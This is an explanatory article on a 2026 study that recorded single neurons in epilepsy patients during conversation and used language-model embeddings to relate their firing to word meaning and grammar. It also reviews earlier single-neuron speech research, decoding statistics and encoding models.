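# Reading grammar and meaning from single neurons during speech: the NIH-funded study of June 2026

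## What was announced, and what "decoding speech" means

*Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, published in *Nature* on 17 June 2026, examines what individual brain cells do just before a person says a word. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the study the same day in *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026). Jing Cai led the work at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and Sydney Cash and Ziv Williams supervised it, according to *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech*, a summary by the hospital group Mass General Brigham. The team recorded 579 neurons in eight people with epilepsy during ordinary conversation and used language-processing software to label the words they spoke.

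NIH calls the team "NIH-funded" but doesn't name a grant or say which of its 27 institutes and centers provided the money. Debara Tucci, director of NIH's National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, comments in the release. Her institute may have contributed, but NIH doesn't say so there. Tucci argues that we must understand how the brain generates speech at this level of detail before we can develop technology that restores it.

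The central claim is that neural activity just before participants spoke predicted many properties of what they said, whatever the topic. These properties include a word's meaning, its role in the sentence and how words group into phrases. Mass General Brigham says the signals occurred up to one second before the word was spoken.

"Predicted" has a statistical sense here. After the participants had spoken aloud, the researchers transcribed the conversations, time-aligned the transcripts with the recordings, and then tested whether the brain activity before each word was associated with that word's properties. They did not decode unspoken thoughts. NIH describes that as a future possibility, writing that brain activity "may one day be used to infer speech-related thoughts".

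### Neurons, spikes and field potentials

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses. It maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and inputs from other neurons push this voltage up or down. If the voltage reaches a threshold, sodium ions rush into the cell, and a slower outflow of potassium ions then restores the starting voltage. This event is called an action potential, or spike. Obien, Deligkaris and colleagues (2015) write in *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings* that a spike lasts less than two thousandths of a second. It measures tens of millivolts inside the cell. Just outside, where an implanted electrode sits, it measures tens to hundreds of microvolts, roughly a hundred to a thousand times less.

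Spikes from a single neuron look much alike, so researchers mostly ignore their size and count them. The usual measure is the firing rate, the number of spikes per second.

An electrode outside the cell has to lie within about 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) of a spike's origin to detect it. A microelectrode array is a small grid or probe of contacts fine enough to do this. Two kinds are common in human research, and *Dual mechanisms of ictal high frequency oscillations in human rhythmic onset seizures*, a study of epileptic seizures, used both. The "Utah" array is a square 4 millimetres on a side, with 96 working contacts that reach 1 millimetre into the brain. The Behnke-Fried electrode has a bundle of eight fine wires that stick out about 4 millimetres beyond the tip of an ordinary clinical electrode. Neither NIH nor Mass General Brigham identifies the model that Cai's team used.

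A contact picks up the electrical activity around it, often including spikes from several neurons at once. Researchers therefore filter the signal to keep its fast part (300 to 3,000 cycles per second), mark each moment when the voltage crosses a threshold, and sort the resulting spikes into groups that each appear to come from one cell. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, call these groups "putative neurons". A total such as 579 is a count of these groups, some of which could in principle contain spikes from two cells or only some of the spikes from one.

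The slow part of the same signal, below 300 cycles per second, is the local field potential, which sums activity from many cells. According to Obien and colleagues, the prevailing view is that it comes mainly from currents at synapses, the junctions between neurons, when many of them are active at the same time. Despite the name, most of this activity comes from remote sites in many brain structures, according to the review *Local Field Potentials*, and a recording at a single point cannot separate nearby activity from remote activity. A spike, by contrast, comes from a cell within a fraction of a millimetre of the contact.

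Adding neurons' signals together can hide information about language. Suppose one of two neighbouring neurons fires more before nouns and the other fires less. The two changes can cancel, so the combined signal looks flat even though both cells distinguish nouns from other words. Brain scans and electrode grids on the brain's surface combine signals from far more than two neurons. In UCSF's *The Intricate Machinery of Human Speech*, Matthew Leonard of the University of California, San Francisco, puts the number at tens of thousands of neurons, "in a combination that we don't really understand".

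A neuron is *tuned* to something when its firing differs reliably between one kind of word or sound and another. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported that one neuron in Leonard's own recordings, which the team nicknamed "Ray", responded to many features of speech but most of all to certain vowel sounds.

Showing that a neuron is tuned is easier than working out what it is tuned to. Kubska and Kamiński retell the best-known case, a neuron in an epilepsy patient that responded to various pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. It also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*, but did not respond when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt. Researchers concluded that the cell was probably tuned to the series. Similarly, a cell that fires more before nouns may be tuned to nouns as such or to something else that distinguishes them from other words. For example, nouns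 more often name things one can see, and they often come at the end of a phrase.

### Why the recordings come from surgical patients

Single-neuron recording in people depends on medical procedures that already require a brain implant, as Kubska and Kamiński explain. Most recordings come from patients with epilepsy. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, surgeons may place electrodes in or on the brain for days or weeks to find where the seizures start, with the aim of removing that tissue. Researchers have smaller opportunities to record when surgeons implant stimulators for Parkinson's disease, and in trials of brain-computer interfaces for paralysed people.

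An earlier study of sleep rhythms, *Travelling spindles create necessary conditions for spike-timing-dependent plasticity in humans*, shows how closely the research follows the treatment. An ethics board of Massachusetts General Hospital's parent institution reviewed the implants. The four patients were monitored for between 4 and 21 days, and whether they had electrodes, and for how long, depended on clinical grounds alone. The research array went into tissue that the surgeons strongly expected to remove anyway, and later did.

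The patients still take on some risk for science. For *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, researchers in Leuven, Belgium, discussed the study with patients at least six weeks before surgery and warned them that the array could cause infection or bleeding. They made no extra incisions and got written consent the evening before the operation. According to NIH, the arrays in Cai's study were in place for epilepsy monitoring, and the team "made use of the opportunity".

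Because of this dependence, such studies have only a handful of participants, all of whom have a neurological illness, and researchers cannot freely choose where to record. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost that draws on an interview with Cai, reports that the team selected areas with intact language function to reduce the problem of studying people who are ill. That helps, but the participants still do not represent the general population.

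The recordings came from the frontotemporal cortex, the parts of the brain's folded outer layer that lie behind the forehead (frontal) and at the side of the head, around ear level (temporal). These parts contain most of the brain's language areas, including Wernicke's area, in the left hemisphere just above the ear. National Geographic's *A New Clue to Where Speech Originates in the Brain* (2026) recounts how Carl Wernicke, in the 1870s, saw patients with damage there who could no longer understand speech and whose own words came out jumbled. Such injuries showed early on which regions are needed for language, but could not show what the cells in those regions do.

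### Encoding, decoding and reconstructing a sentence

"Scientists eavesdropped on the brain. They discovered how our thoughts become speech." So runs, in translation, the headline of Geekweek's *Naukowcy podsłuchali mózg. Odkryli, jak nasze myśli stają się mową*, a Polish report on the study. A reader could take it to mean any of three quite different achievements:

- **Encoding:** a model takes in features of the words and predicts how a neuron will fire.
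- **Decoding:** a model takes in the firing and predicts a property of the word, such as whether it is a noun.
- **Sentence reconstruction:** a system takes in the firing and produces the words themselves, in order.

A hypothetical neuron illustrates the differences. Suppose a burst means at least four spikes in the half second before a word, and the neuron bursts before 60 per cent of nouns and 15 per cent of all other words.

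An encoding model of this cell takes one input, whether the next word is a noun, and outputs the probability of a burst, which is 0.60 for nouns and 0.15 for other words. The model captures something real about the neuron, but the fit is loose because four in ten nouns come without a burst.

Decoding runs the other way, and for that one must also know how common nouns are. Say that one word in five is a noun. In 1,000 words there are then 200 nouns, of which 120 follow a burst, and 800 other words, of which 120 also follow a burst. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a burst announces a noun:

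P(noun | burst) = (0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80) = 0.50

The burst raises the probability of a noun from one in five to one in two. That is well above chance, and with enough words the result would be statistically conclusive.

How accurate the neuron appears depends on the mix of words in the test. A decoder that guesses "noun" after every burst and "not a noun" otherwise gets 800 of the 1,000 words right (120 nouns and 680 others), but so does one that uses no brain data and always answers "not a noun". If the test had equal numbers of nouns and other words, the first decoder would get 72.5 per cent right, against 50 per cent for blind guessing. A percentage therefore means little without a baseline, and the NIH release gives neither a percentage nor a baseline.

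Identifying the word itself is much harder. Suppose the speaker draws on 10,000 equally likely words, of which 2,000 are nouns. Without a recording, a guess at the next word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. After a burst, the best guess is a noun, and the chance of picking the right one is 1 in 4,000. Even a perfect noun detector would raise the chance only to 1 in 2,000. In real speech, some words are far more likely than others and context narrows the choice a great deal, but that help comes from knowledge of the language and would be available without an electrode.

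More neurons would help, provided they are tuned to different things. Ten unrelated yes-or-no properties, each true of half the vocabulary, would narrow 10,000 words to about ten. This is the appeal of a population code, in which the joint activity of many cells carries information that no single cell does. But a decoder that reads each property correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors, would get all ten right for only about 35 per cent of words. A working system must do this for word after word and also detect when each word begins, whereas Cai's team could take the start times from the transcripts.

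Some reports describe decoding, and others describe systems that produce speech. In 2024 Harvard Medical School announced a decoding result, in which a team there and at Massachusetts General Hospital, with Williams as senior author, used the activity of single neurons to predict the meaning of words that people heard. In July 2026 Neuroscience News reported on a system that produces speech, an implant that a person with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a paralysing disease, used to express 2.7 million words over two years.

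The NIH release of June 2026 describes decoding. According to its subheading, AI models predict the "grammar, meaning, and context of spoken sentences" from neuronal data, and its text describes recordings that predict properties of upcoming speech. NIH does not report reconstructing the sentences themselves. Dolan's article adds a description of encoding, in which the models take in the words and predict the neurons' firing. The two descriptions are compatible because a reliable link between a word's properties and a neuron's firing can support a model in either direction.

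People in conversation say two or three words a second, so the second before a word is largely filled with earlier words. A noun is likely after "the", so a neuron that merely reacted to the speaker having said "the" would seem to predict nouns, with no planning involved. Neither NIH nor Mass General Brigham explains how the team distinguished such reactions from planning.

Murphy (2026), in *Formal Properties of Language as Constraints on Neural Dynamics*, argues more generally that successful prediction does not establish the underlying mechanism. The phrase "old men and women", for example, can group as "old men" plus "women" or as "old" applied to both. Murphy simulated several rules by which neural populations might combine words into such groups. The grouping was easiest to decode under rules Murphy had already excluded because they violate formal properties that any mechanism for language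 would have to preserve. These results come from simulations and rely on Murphy's own criteria for exclusion, so they do not count against any particular recording. But a decoder needs only some difference in neural activity that correlates with the grammar, whether or not the brain uses that difference to build the sentence.

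## Up to 2024: single neurons for speech sounds and word meanings

### Lesions and brain scans

Before brain scanning, the main evidence on language in the brain came from injuries like those Wernicke saw and from surgeons who stimulated the exposed brain electrically. Price (2012), in *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years*, traces the most popular model to Broca, Wernicke and Lichtheim in the late 19th century and Geschwind in the mid-20th. In this model, Wernicke's area recognizes heard words and the lower part of the left frontal lobe produces words. Positron emission tomography (PET) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which both track blood flow, then showed that spoken and written language engage many areas at once.

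Brain scans, like injuries, could not show what a single neuron does. According to *The Brain from Within*, the smallest cube of grey matter that fMRI can resolve contains millions of neurons, and the scan cannot show how many of them are firing. fMRI is also slow. The blood response it measures takes three to six seconds, whereas *Automatic Speech Recognition from Neural Signals* reports that a single vowel or consonant can last as little as 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). In conversation, a speaker says another six to eighteen words before the response to the first one arrives.

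Ojemann (2013), in *Human Temporal Cortical Single Neuron Activity during Language*, separates methods that find regions *essential* to a function from those that find regions *participating* in it. Damage and electrical stimulation identify essential regions, because they show that a function fails when a region stops working. Scans and electrode recordings identify participating regions. A neuron that fires before every noun takes part in speech in some way, but the speaker might talk just as well without it.

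### Early recordings during awake surgery

George Ojemann, a neurosurgeon at the University of Washington in Seattle, began recording single neurons during language tasks in 1985. His patients were having part of the brain, usually in a temporal lobe, removed to treat epilepsy. The brain's surface has no sensation, so the patients could stay awake for several hours of the operation while the surgeon mapped their language areas, and some agreed to take part in experiments. Ojemann's team used one to four fine electrodes at a time and could separate the spikes of one to four neurons. Each study pooled recordings of 17 to 105 neurons from 9 to 34 patients.

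In short tasks, patients listened to single words and repeated them, named pictures of objects aloud or silently, or read single words. For comparison, they heard tones, everyday noises and speech played backwards, or matched a spatial feature of the pictures they had named. The matching task used the same pictures but did not require patients to find a word.

The results did not fit the lesion evidence, which shows that temporal lobe damage disturbs language only when it is on the dominant side, usually the left. Naming a picture aloud changed the firing rate of 30 per cent of 50 neurons on the left and 32 per cent of 28 on the right. For reading, the shares were 20 per cent of 46 on the left and 32 per cent of 25 on the right. These samples are too small to establish that the two sides are equal (only nine neurons on the right responded during naming), but they show that cells on both sides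 take part. Brain imaging in *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* also found small language-responsive regions in both hemispheres.

Much of the change was a drop in firing, which accounted for 75 per cent of the changes on the left side during naming aloud. The same drop appeared when patients named pictures silently, which counts against an early suggestion that the brain damps these cells to block out the sound of the person's own voice. In memory experiments, 57 per cent of 239 neurons fired differently when patients had to identify an item and remember it than when they only identified it. Most of these neurons fired more, including some that had gone quiet during plain naming. Drawing on such experiments, Ojemann came to favour the hypothesis that these neurons are active while a person learns a word and fall quiet once the word is thoroughly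 familiar. Patients saw the same item and gave the same spoken response whether or not they had to remember it, so a neuron's response to a word depends partly on what the person is doing with the word.

Ojemann rarely found a neuron whose firing depended on which word the patient heard or said. One exception was a neuron in the right superior temporal gyrus, the uppermost fold of the temporal lobe. It fired in the same way to six words of a 20-word list both times the patient heard them, probably because those words shared certain speech sounds. Neurons also tended to specialise by task. Only 9 per cent of 63 neurons changed their firing in the same direction for naming and reading. In one bilingual patient, a neuron's firing dropped during naming in English but not during naming of the same pictures in Spanish. Neighbouring neurons also behaved differently from one another. None of the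 21 sets of two or three adjacent neurons had more than one member that responded to naming or reading.

Because neighbouring neurons differ this much, an electrode that records only a handful of them gives a poor picture of the tissue around it. Surgery also left little time, so Ojemann avoided complex tasks. He recorded only from tissue that the surgeon was about to remove, which ruled out every site that stimulation had shown to be essential for language. The tasks also left out most of language. Someone who names a picture of a dog has to find the word "dog" but doesn't have to fit it into a sentence.

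### Neuropixels probes

Electrodes for the operating room improved slowly. *High-density single-unit human cortical recordings using the Neuropixels probe* (Chung, Sellers and colleagues, 2022) reports that a sharp metal electrode typically records one neuron at a time and that the eight-wire Behnke-Fried bundle most often records one or two. The Utah array can record more neurons, but it does not sample the different depths of the cortex and does not give good signals until hours after insertion, when most operations are over.

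Engineers first built the Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle 10 millimetres long, for animal research. It has 960 contacts, each 12 micrometres across, and can record from 384 of them at once. The needle is long enough to pass all the way through the cortex. Its contacts are so close together that several pick up the same spike, each at a slightly different strength. Software uses this pattern to tell neighbouring cells apart and to follow a cell when the brain shifts.

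Chung and colleagues tried the probe in 15 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. It worked in eight of them, where 11 insertions yielded 596 neurons, between 11 and 94 per insertion. Broken probes caused three of the seven failures and electrical noise caused another three. In the remaining patient, the probe detected no spikes. The team largely solved the breakage and noise problems during the study, and the last six patients all gave usable spikes. Movement was harder to deal with. Heartbeat and breathing make the brain pulsate, and awake patients shift slightly. The probe moved by about 250 micrometres on average relative to the tissue, more than twice the distance at which a contact can detect a spike. Recordings with more movement tended to yield fewer neurons.

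The recordings lasted between 10 and 23 minutes, long enough for only a few hundred short sentences. In *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026) note that reported recordings in people had come from only a few American centres, and describe six patients of their own in the United Kingdom.

### Speech sounds in the temporal lobe

The San Francisco group then studied how people hear speech. Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, inserted probes at nine places in the superior temporal gyrus of eight awake patients having surgery for epilepsy or a tumour. Seven patients had probes on the left side and one on the right. They heard 110 sentences from 103 speakers, with ten of the sentences played ten times each, for a total of a little over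 eight minutes. Of the 685 neurons recorded, 420 (61 per cent) fired differently during speech than during silence.

Many of these cells responded to a family of sounds that speakers produce in a similar way. One responded to nasal sounds such as "m" and "n", another to hissing sounds such as "s" and "f", and another to vowels made with the tongue high and forward. None of these three responded to only one *phoneme*, the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another. Other neurons fired only when a sentence began after a silence, whatever its sounds.

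Several features of speech change together. A stressed syllable, for instance, tends to be both louder and higher in pitch. To separate their effects, Leonard and colleagues described every moment of the recordings with 44 features in six classes: sentence onsets, types of consonant and vowel, pitch, loudness, stress, and the predictability of sounds and words. They then fitted an encoding model to each neuron:

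predicted firing at time *t* = baseline + sum over features *f* and delays *τ* of β(*τ*, *f*) × S(*f*, *t* − *τ*)

S is the value of a feature at a given moment, and the weight β measures how strongly that feature, at that delay, raises or lowers the neuron's firing. The team fitted the weights on 80 per cent of the data and used them to predict the firing in the remaining 20 per cent. As a baseline, they refitted the model 50 times with the neural data and speech features shifted out of alignment by up to half a second. They counted a neuron as tuned if its aligned model did better, on average, than at least 47 of the 50 misaligned ones. By this test, 287 neurons were tuned to at least one feature in the list.

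The correlation between predicted and actual firing averaged 0.18 and reached 0.55 for the best neuron. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in firing that the model's 44 features explain, which is about 3 per cent at the average correlation and 30 per cent for the best neuron. Some of the unexplained variation is unavoidable, since a neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice.

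Removing one class of features at a time showed how much each contributed on its own. Every site had a dominant class, which was pitch at four sites, type of consonant or vowel at another four, and sentence onset at the last. The dominant class accounted for only 25 to 62 per cent of these separate contributions, and the other classes accounted for the rest among neurons at the same site. The superior temporal gyrus is much more mixed than the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex and neurons stacked above one another mostly respond to the same narrow band of frequencies. The neurons also tracked pitch relative to the speaker's own range better than absolute pitch, so a rise in a deep voice and a rise in a high one could have similar effects.

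The team also reconstructed the sound spectrum of a sentence from the neurons' combined activity. They trained the decoder on nine of the repeated sentences and tested it on the tenth. The reconstructions were accurate, as measured by their correlation with the true spectrum, and different sites contributed complementary information.

Four patients had earlier heard the same sentences with electrodes on the surface of the brain. For one of them, the team compared the surface signal with the spikes recorded later at the same spot. The fast component of the surface signal (70 to 150 cycles per second) followed the activity of the neurons underneath, with a correlation of about 0.5 for individual cells, and it matched the deeper cells most closely. Surface recordings therefore reflect spikes, including those of cells deep in the cortex. Kirill Nourski of the University of Iowa, who took no part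 in the work, told The Transmitter that one might have expected the upper layers to contribute most.

The patients in this study only listened. As in Ojemann's work, the probes went into tissue that the surgeons planned to remove, and in all but one case stimulation had shown that this tissue was not critical for language. The 44 features included how predictable each word was from the words before it, but not its part of speech or its place in a phrase.

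### Sounds and word parts before speech

Ziv Williams's group at Massachusetts General Hospital studied people who were about to speak. In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) recorded 272 neurons in five patients who were having deep brain stimulators implanted. During this operation, the surgeon's electrodes often pass through part of the left prefrontal cortex on their way to a deeper target. The team recorded there with a Neuropixels probe, in the back part of the middle frontal gyrus, a region that brain imaging had linked to planning words and building sentences. Jing Cai and Sydney Cash, who later worked with Williams on the 2026 study, were co-authors.

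The patients described scenes on a screen, such as a dog chasing a cat. Highlighting in the picture prompted the form of the sentence, either "The cat was chasing the mouse" or "The mouse was being chased by the cat". The patients had to find the words themselves, so their neurons could not simply be reacting to words they had just heard. Together they produced 4,263 words.

Khanna and colleagues sorted phonemes into ten groups, mostly by where in the mouth a speaker makes them. The first sounds of "like" and "bike" fall in different groups, because the tongue behind the teeth forms the "l" and the lips form the "b". For each neuron, a regression model used the groups of sounds in a word to predict the number of spikes in the half second before the word. This model fitted better than one without the sounds for 127 neurons (47 per cent), at a significance threshold of 0.01. Of these, 56 (21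 per cent of all those recorded) were tuned to a specific group of sounds after a correction for the number of groups tested.

Similar tests found 68 neurons (25 per cent) tuned to particular syllables and 31 (11 per cent) whose firing differed when a word contained a prefix or suffix such as "re-" or "-ed". Linguists call these meaningful parts of words *morphemes*. A syllable neuron that fired most before a given syllable fired less when the same sounds came in reverse order, as in "god" and "dog", or were split between two syllables.

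To measure how much information the whole group of neurons carried, the team trained decoders on three quarters of the words and tested them on the rest. They scored the decoders by the "area under the curve" (AUC), the probability that a decoder gives a higher score to a random word with the feature than to a random word without it. Guessing gives 0.5, however rare the feature is, and perfect performance gives 1. Williams told The Transmitter that correcting for how often sounds occur "keeps you honest". The AUC was 0.75 for groups of sounds, 0.67 for syllables and 0.76 for the presence of a prefix or suffix. The team estimated from the data that chance levels were between 0.48 and 0.52.

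To check that the neurons were not just reacting to the previous word, the team repeated the analysis without words that followed another word containing the same sound. The AUC for sounds fell only slightly, to 0.72. For the tests on single neurons, they also dropped words whose half-second windows overlapped. These steps may not rule out such reactions entirely, since words that share no sounds, like "the" and "cat", often occur together.

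Three of the patients also listened to words, so the team could compare listening with planning in the same 126 neurons. During listening, 37 cells were tuned to speech sounds, and a decoder could identify the sounds with an AUC of 0.70. Only ten cells were tuned during both listening and planning, and Khanna and colleagues conclude that speaking and listening engage largely distinct sets of neurons. The count of ten is weak evidence for that, because about eight cells would be tuned during both by chance if a fifth of the 126 were tuned during planning, as in the full sample. The decoding results are better evidence, because a decoder using the activity of the listening cells could not identify the sounds of planned words (an AUC of 0.48).

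Decoding was most accurate for prefixes and suffixes about 400 milliseconds before the word, for sounds about 200 milliseconds before it and for syllables about 70 milliseconds before it. This fits theories in which a speaker first retrieves the meaningful parts of a word (morphemes), then its sounds, and then arranges those sounds into syllables. Nourski told The Transmitter that he would have expected sounds to come before morphemes. The statistical support for this order is weaker than it looks, because the team compared 50 random divisions of the same data from five people, and such divisions are not independent. The early signal for suffixes could also have come from neurons that responded to verbs or to the middle of a sentence, because words ending in "-ing" or "-ed" are often verbs, and the verb tends to come at the same point in descriptions this similar. The models allowed for the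 length of the word, but that does not rule out either possibility.

### Categories of meaning

A few months later the same group reported on comprehension in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024), the study behind Harvard Medical School's 2024 announcement. They recorded in much the same part of the left prefrontal cortex, again during the implantation of deep brain stimulators. Fine tungsten electrodes recorded 133 neurons in ten patients, and Neuropixels probes recorded 154 in another three. Neuropixels yielded far more neurons per session, about 51 compared with about 5 for tungsten.

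Each patient heard about 130 sentences, all eight words long, such as "The child bent down to smell the rose". The team grouped the words by meaning using an embedding, which represented each word as 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. An algorithm then sorted the words into nine clusters, which the team labelled actions, states, objects, food, animals, nature, people and family, names, and relations of space and time.

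For each neuron and each category, Jamali and colleagues compared the firing rate after words in that category with the rate after all other words, and corrected for having run nine tests. The difference was significant for at least one category in 19 of the 133 neurons recorded with tungsten electrodes (14 per cent) and 29 of the 154 recorded with Neuropixels probes (19 per cent). With this correction, roughly one neuron in twenty would show a significant difference by chance even if none had any tuning, or about seven of the 133. Nineteen is well above that, though a few of the 19 may be chance results. Sixteen of the 19 responded to only one category.

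The strength of tuning was moderate. The team measured it with a selectivity index:

SI = |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the average firing rate for words in the category and *b* is the rate for all other words. An index of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that the neuron fired for only one of the two groups. The 19 neurons averaged 0.32. A cell with that value fires almost twice as much for one group as for the other, so a neuron tuned to food still fires for plenty of words that have nothing to do with food.

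A decoder that used all the tuned tungsten-recorded neurons together identified a word's category correctly 31 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for guessing among the nine categories. The figure was 29 per cent for the Neuropixels patients and 36 per cent for all 13 patients combined. Choosing neurons because they are tuned and then testing them on words from the same recordings can inflate such results, but two checks make this less of a concern. Decoding worked about as well with neurons picked at random from the whole sample. In three patients, a decoder trained on the sentences was right 28 per cent of the time on a story about Elvis Presley, which had a quite different style and in which more than half of the words were new.

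The team then found evidence that the neurons were not responding to sound alone. Across 115 neurons, firing differed more between words that sound the same but belong to different categories of meaning, such as "sun" and "son", than between words that sound different but have related meanings, such as "son" and "sister". In another test, 27 of 48 neurons distinguished real words from invented ones like "blicket".

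To test whether context matters, Jamali and colleagues played seven patients the same words in scrambled order, for example "to pirate with in bike took is one". The average selectivity of nine tuned neurons fell from 0.34 in sentences to 0.19 in the scrambled lists, while their overall firing stayed about the same. In the Neuropixels recordings, selectivity fell from 0.39 to 0.29. The team concludes that the neurons respond to the meaning a word has in its sentence rather than to a fixed meaning. But some of the drop may be a statistical effect, because the team picked these neurons for their high selectivity in sentences, and anything picked for a high score tends to score lower on a second test.

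In a separate analysis that also pointed to context, the team used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from the words before it. The decoder identified the category of the most predictable tenth of words 26 per cent of the time and that of the least predictable tenth only 10 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. So the neurons carried information about the sentence so far, but it is less clear how much they added when a new word arrived. If the cells only followed the general topic, the decoder would still do well on "carrots" in a sentence about salad and badly on an unexpected word.

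### Grammar and free speech

Scrambling a sentence removes its grammar, but it also removes its overall meaning and makes each word harder to predict. Any of these changes could have caused the drop in selectivity that Jamali and colleagues found. A test of grammar needs to change the structure and keep the rest as constant as possible. Khanna and colleagues used scene descriptions that come close to this, since "The cat was chasing the mouse" and "The mouse was being chased by the cat" describe the same event with nearly the same words. But they analyzed the makeup of individual words, and they state that they did not test how speakers arrange words into sentences.

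Jamali and colleagues likewise say it is unknown how the brain combines word meanings into the meanings of phrases and sentences. They also did not know whether a neuron that responds when someone hears "sun" would respond when the same person says it, or whether the temporal lobe contains similar cells. In The Transmitter, Elliot Murphy of the University of Texas Health Science Center commented on the two speech-sound studies and said it was an open question how far single-neuron findings can explain grammar and meaning. Williams said there that future work would turn to the "complex strings of words" that make up phrases and sentences.

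Ordinary conversation is harder to study than any of these tasks. Leonard and colleagues could play a sentence ten times and average the responses, and Khanna and colleagues could prompt the sentence they wanted. People in conversation rarely repeat a sentence, and they choose their own words. Common words tend to be short, nouns tend to follow "the", and each topic has its own vocabulary, so sound, meaning, grammar and position vary together. To separate them, researchers need detailed descriptions, in context, of thousands of words that nobody selected in advance.

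## 2021 to 2025: language models as a yardstick for brain activity

People in conversation rarely repeat a sentence, so researchers cannot reduce the noise in their recordings by averaging repeated responses. In The Transmitter's *AI model helps decode brain activity underlying conversation*, Sydney Cash says that brain activity during unrestricted conversation is almost entirely unmapped, largely because the tools to track it are only now emerging.

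A language model is software that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. It represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. A patient who says "dog" once and "puppy" once gives researchers two measurements of whatever the two embeddings have in common, even though neither word is repeated. Over several thousand words, each number in the embedding takes high and low values many times, so researchers can test whether brain activity rises and falls with it.

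### From a transcript to a prediction

The embeddings that Jamali and colleagues used to sort words by meaning were static, so a word had the same 300 numbers wherever it appeared. Newer models such as GPT-2 produce contextual embeddings. Given a transcript, the model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each word, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a word's numbers using other words in the text. The largest version, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers, so it produces 48 different lists of 1,600 numbers for each word.

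Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first high for words about money and the second high for words about landscape. At the lookup stage, "bank" might be (0.5, 0.5) in both "She paid the money into the bank" and "She rowed the boat to the bank". A few layers later, it might be (0.9, 0.1) in the first sentence and (0.1, 0.9) in the second. Real embeddings work similarly, but their individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

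GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only earlier words can change a word's embedding. In "The bank was closed" and "The bank was muddy", "bank" has the same embedding in every layer, although the speaker knew from the start which kind of bank they meant. BERT, another widely used model, uses the words on both sides.

The next step is to fit an encoding model. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, fitted a separate one for each recording site and each moment from two seconds before a word to two seconds after it. Like the model that Leonard and colleagues used, each one is a weighted sum of features, but here the features are the numbers in the word's embedding. Because these encoding models are linear, they can only add up what the embedding already contains. A more flexible model could compute new features, so a good prediction would be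 weaker evidence about the language model.

A model with 1,600 weights can fit a small recording perfectly, including its noise. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and score the model only on words left out of the fitting. *Scale matters* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divided the words of a 30-minute podcast into ten parts and predicted the brain activity for each part using a model fitted to the other nine. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

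Scores tend to peak in the middle layers. Hong and colleagues suggest that the early layers gradually build up a word's meaning in context, and that the last layers are less useful for predicting brain activity because they specialise in predicting the next word. They compared models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). Larger models predicted brain activity better, but the improvement levelled off at about 7 billion parameters.

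### A first study of live conversation

Jing Cai, Ziv Williams and Sydney Cash were using language models to study live conversation three years before the single-neuron study appeared. In *Natural language processing models reveal neural dynamics of human conversation*, Cai, Hadjinicolaou and colleagues (2024) recorded 14 patients with epilepsy while each talked with an experimenter for about an hour. The team posted the work as a preprint in 2023, and *Nature Communications* later published it (Mass General Brigham, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reveal the Neural Dynamics of Human Conversation*). The figures here come from the preprint's 2024 revision.

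The patients spoke and heard 86,637 words in total. Their electrodes provided 1,910 channels in 39 brain areas across both hemispheres. These channels recorded local field potentials, not the spikes of single neurons. The team measured signal strength in five frequency bands between 8 and 170 cycles per second.

Cai and colleagues ran the transcripts through the smallest version of GPT-2 and correlated each channel with the embedding's numbers one at a time, instead of fitting the weighted sum described above. Among the channels with a significant correlation, the average correlation was 0.12 for speaking and 0.10 for listening. When the team shuffled the brain activity across words, the average fell to 0.02.

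A correlation of 0.12 means that, even in the channels that passed the test, a typical matching number from the embedding explained only about 1.4 per cent of the variance in the signal (0.12² = 0.0144). The share was 1 per cent for listening and 0.04 per cent after shuffling. A weighted sum of many numbers might have explained more. Such a small correlation can still be statistically significant because the patients spoke 2,728 words each on average. In a single test on that many independent words, any correlation above about 0.04 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

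Channels with significant correlations were widespread. For speaking, their share was highest in the left precentral cortex, which helps control movement (21 per cent of channels). For listening, it was highest in the superior temporal cortex (23 per cent on the left and 25 per cent on the right). The later layers of GPT-2, which reflect more of the context, matched slightly more channels than the early layers (14 against 12 per cent for speaking, and 18 against 14 per cent for listening).

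Four of the patients also did a control task in which they listened to prepared sentences and repeated them. For the pairs of channel and embedding number that had correlated significantly in conversation, the average correlation fell from 0.13 in conversation to 0.09 in the control task for speaking, and from 0.11 to 0.07 for listening. Cai and colleagues conclude that the signals were specific to conversation.

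Two statistical effects distort that comparison in opposite directions. As with Jamali and colleagues' scrambled lists, the team had picked these pairs for their high scores in the first test, which exaggerates the drop. But each patient said and heard only about 235 words in the control task, and the team averaged the absolute values of the correlations. In a sample that small, chance alone gives an average of about 0.05, which makes the drop look smaller.

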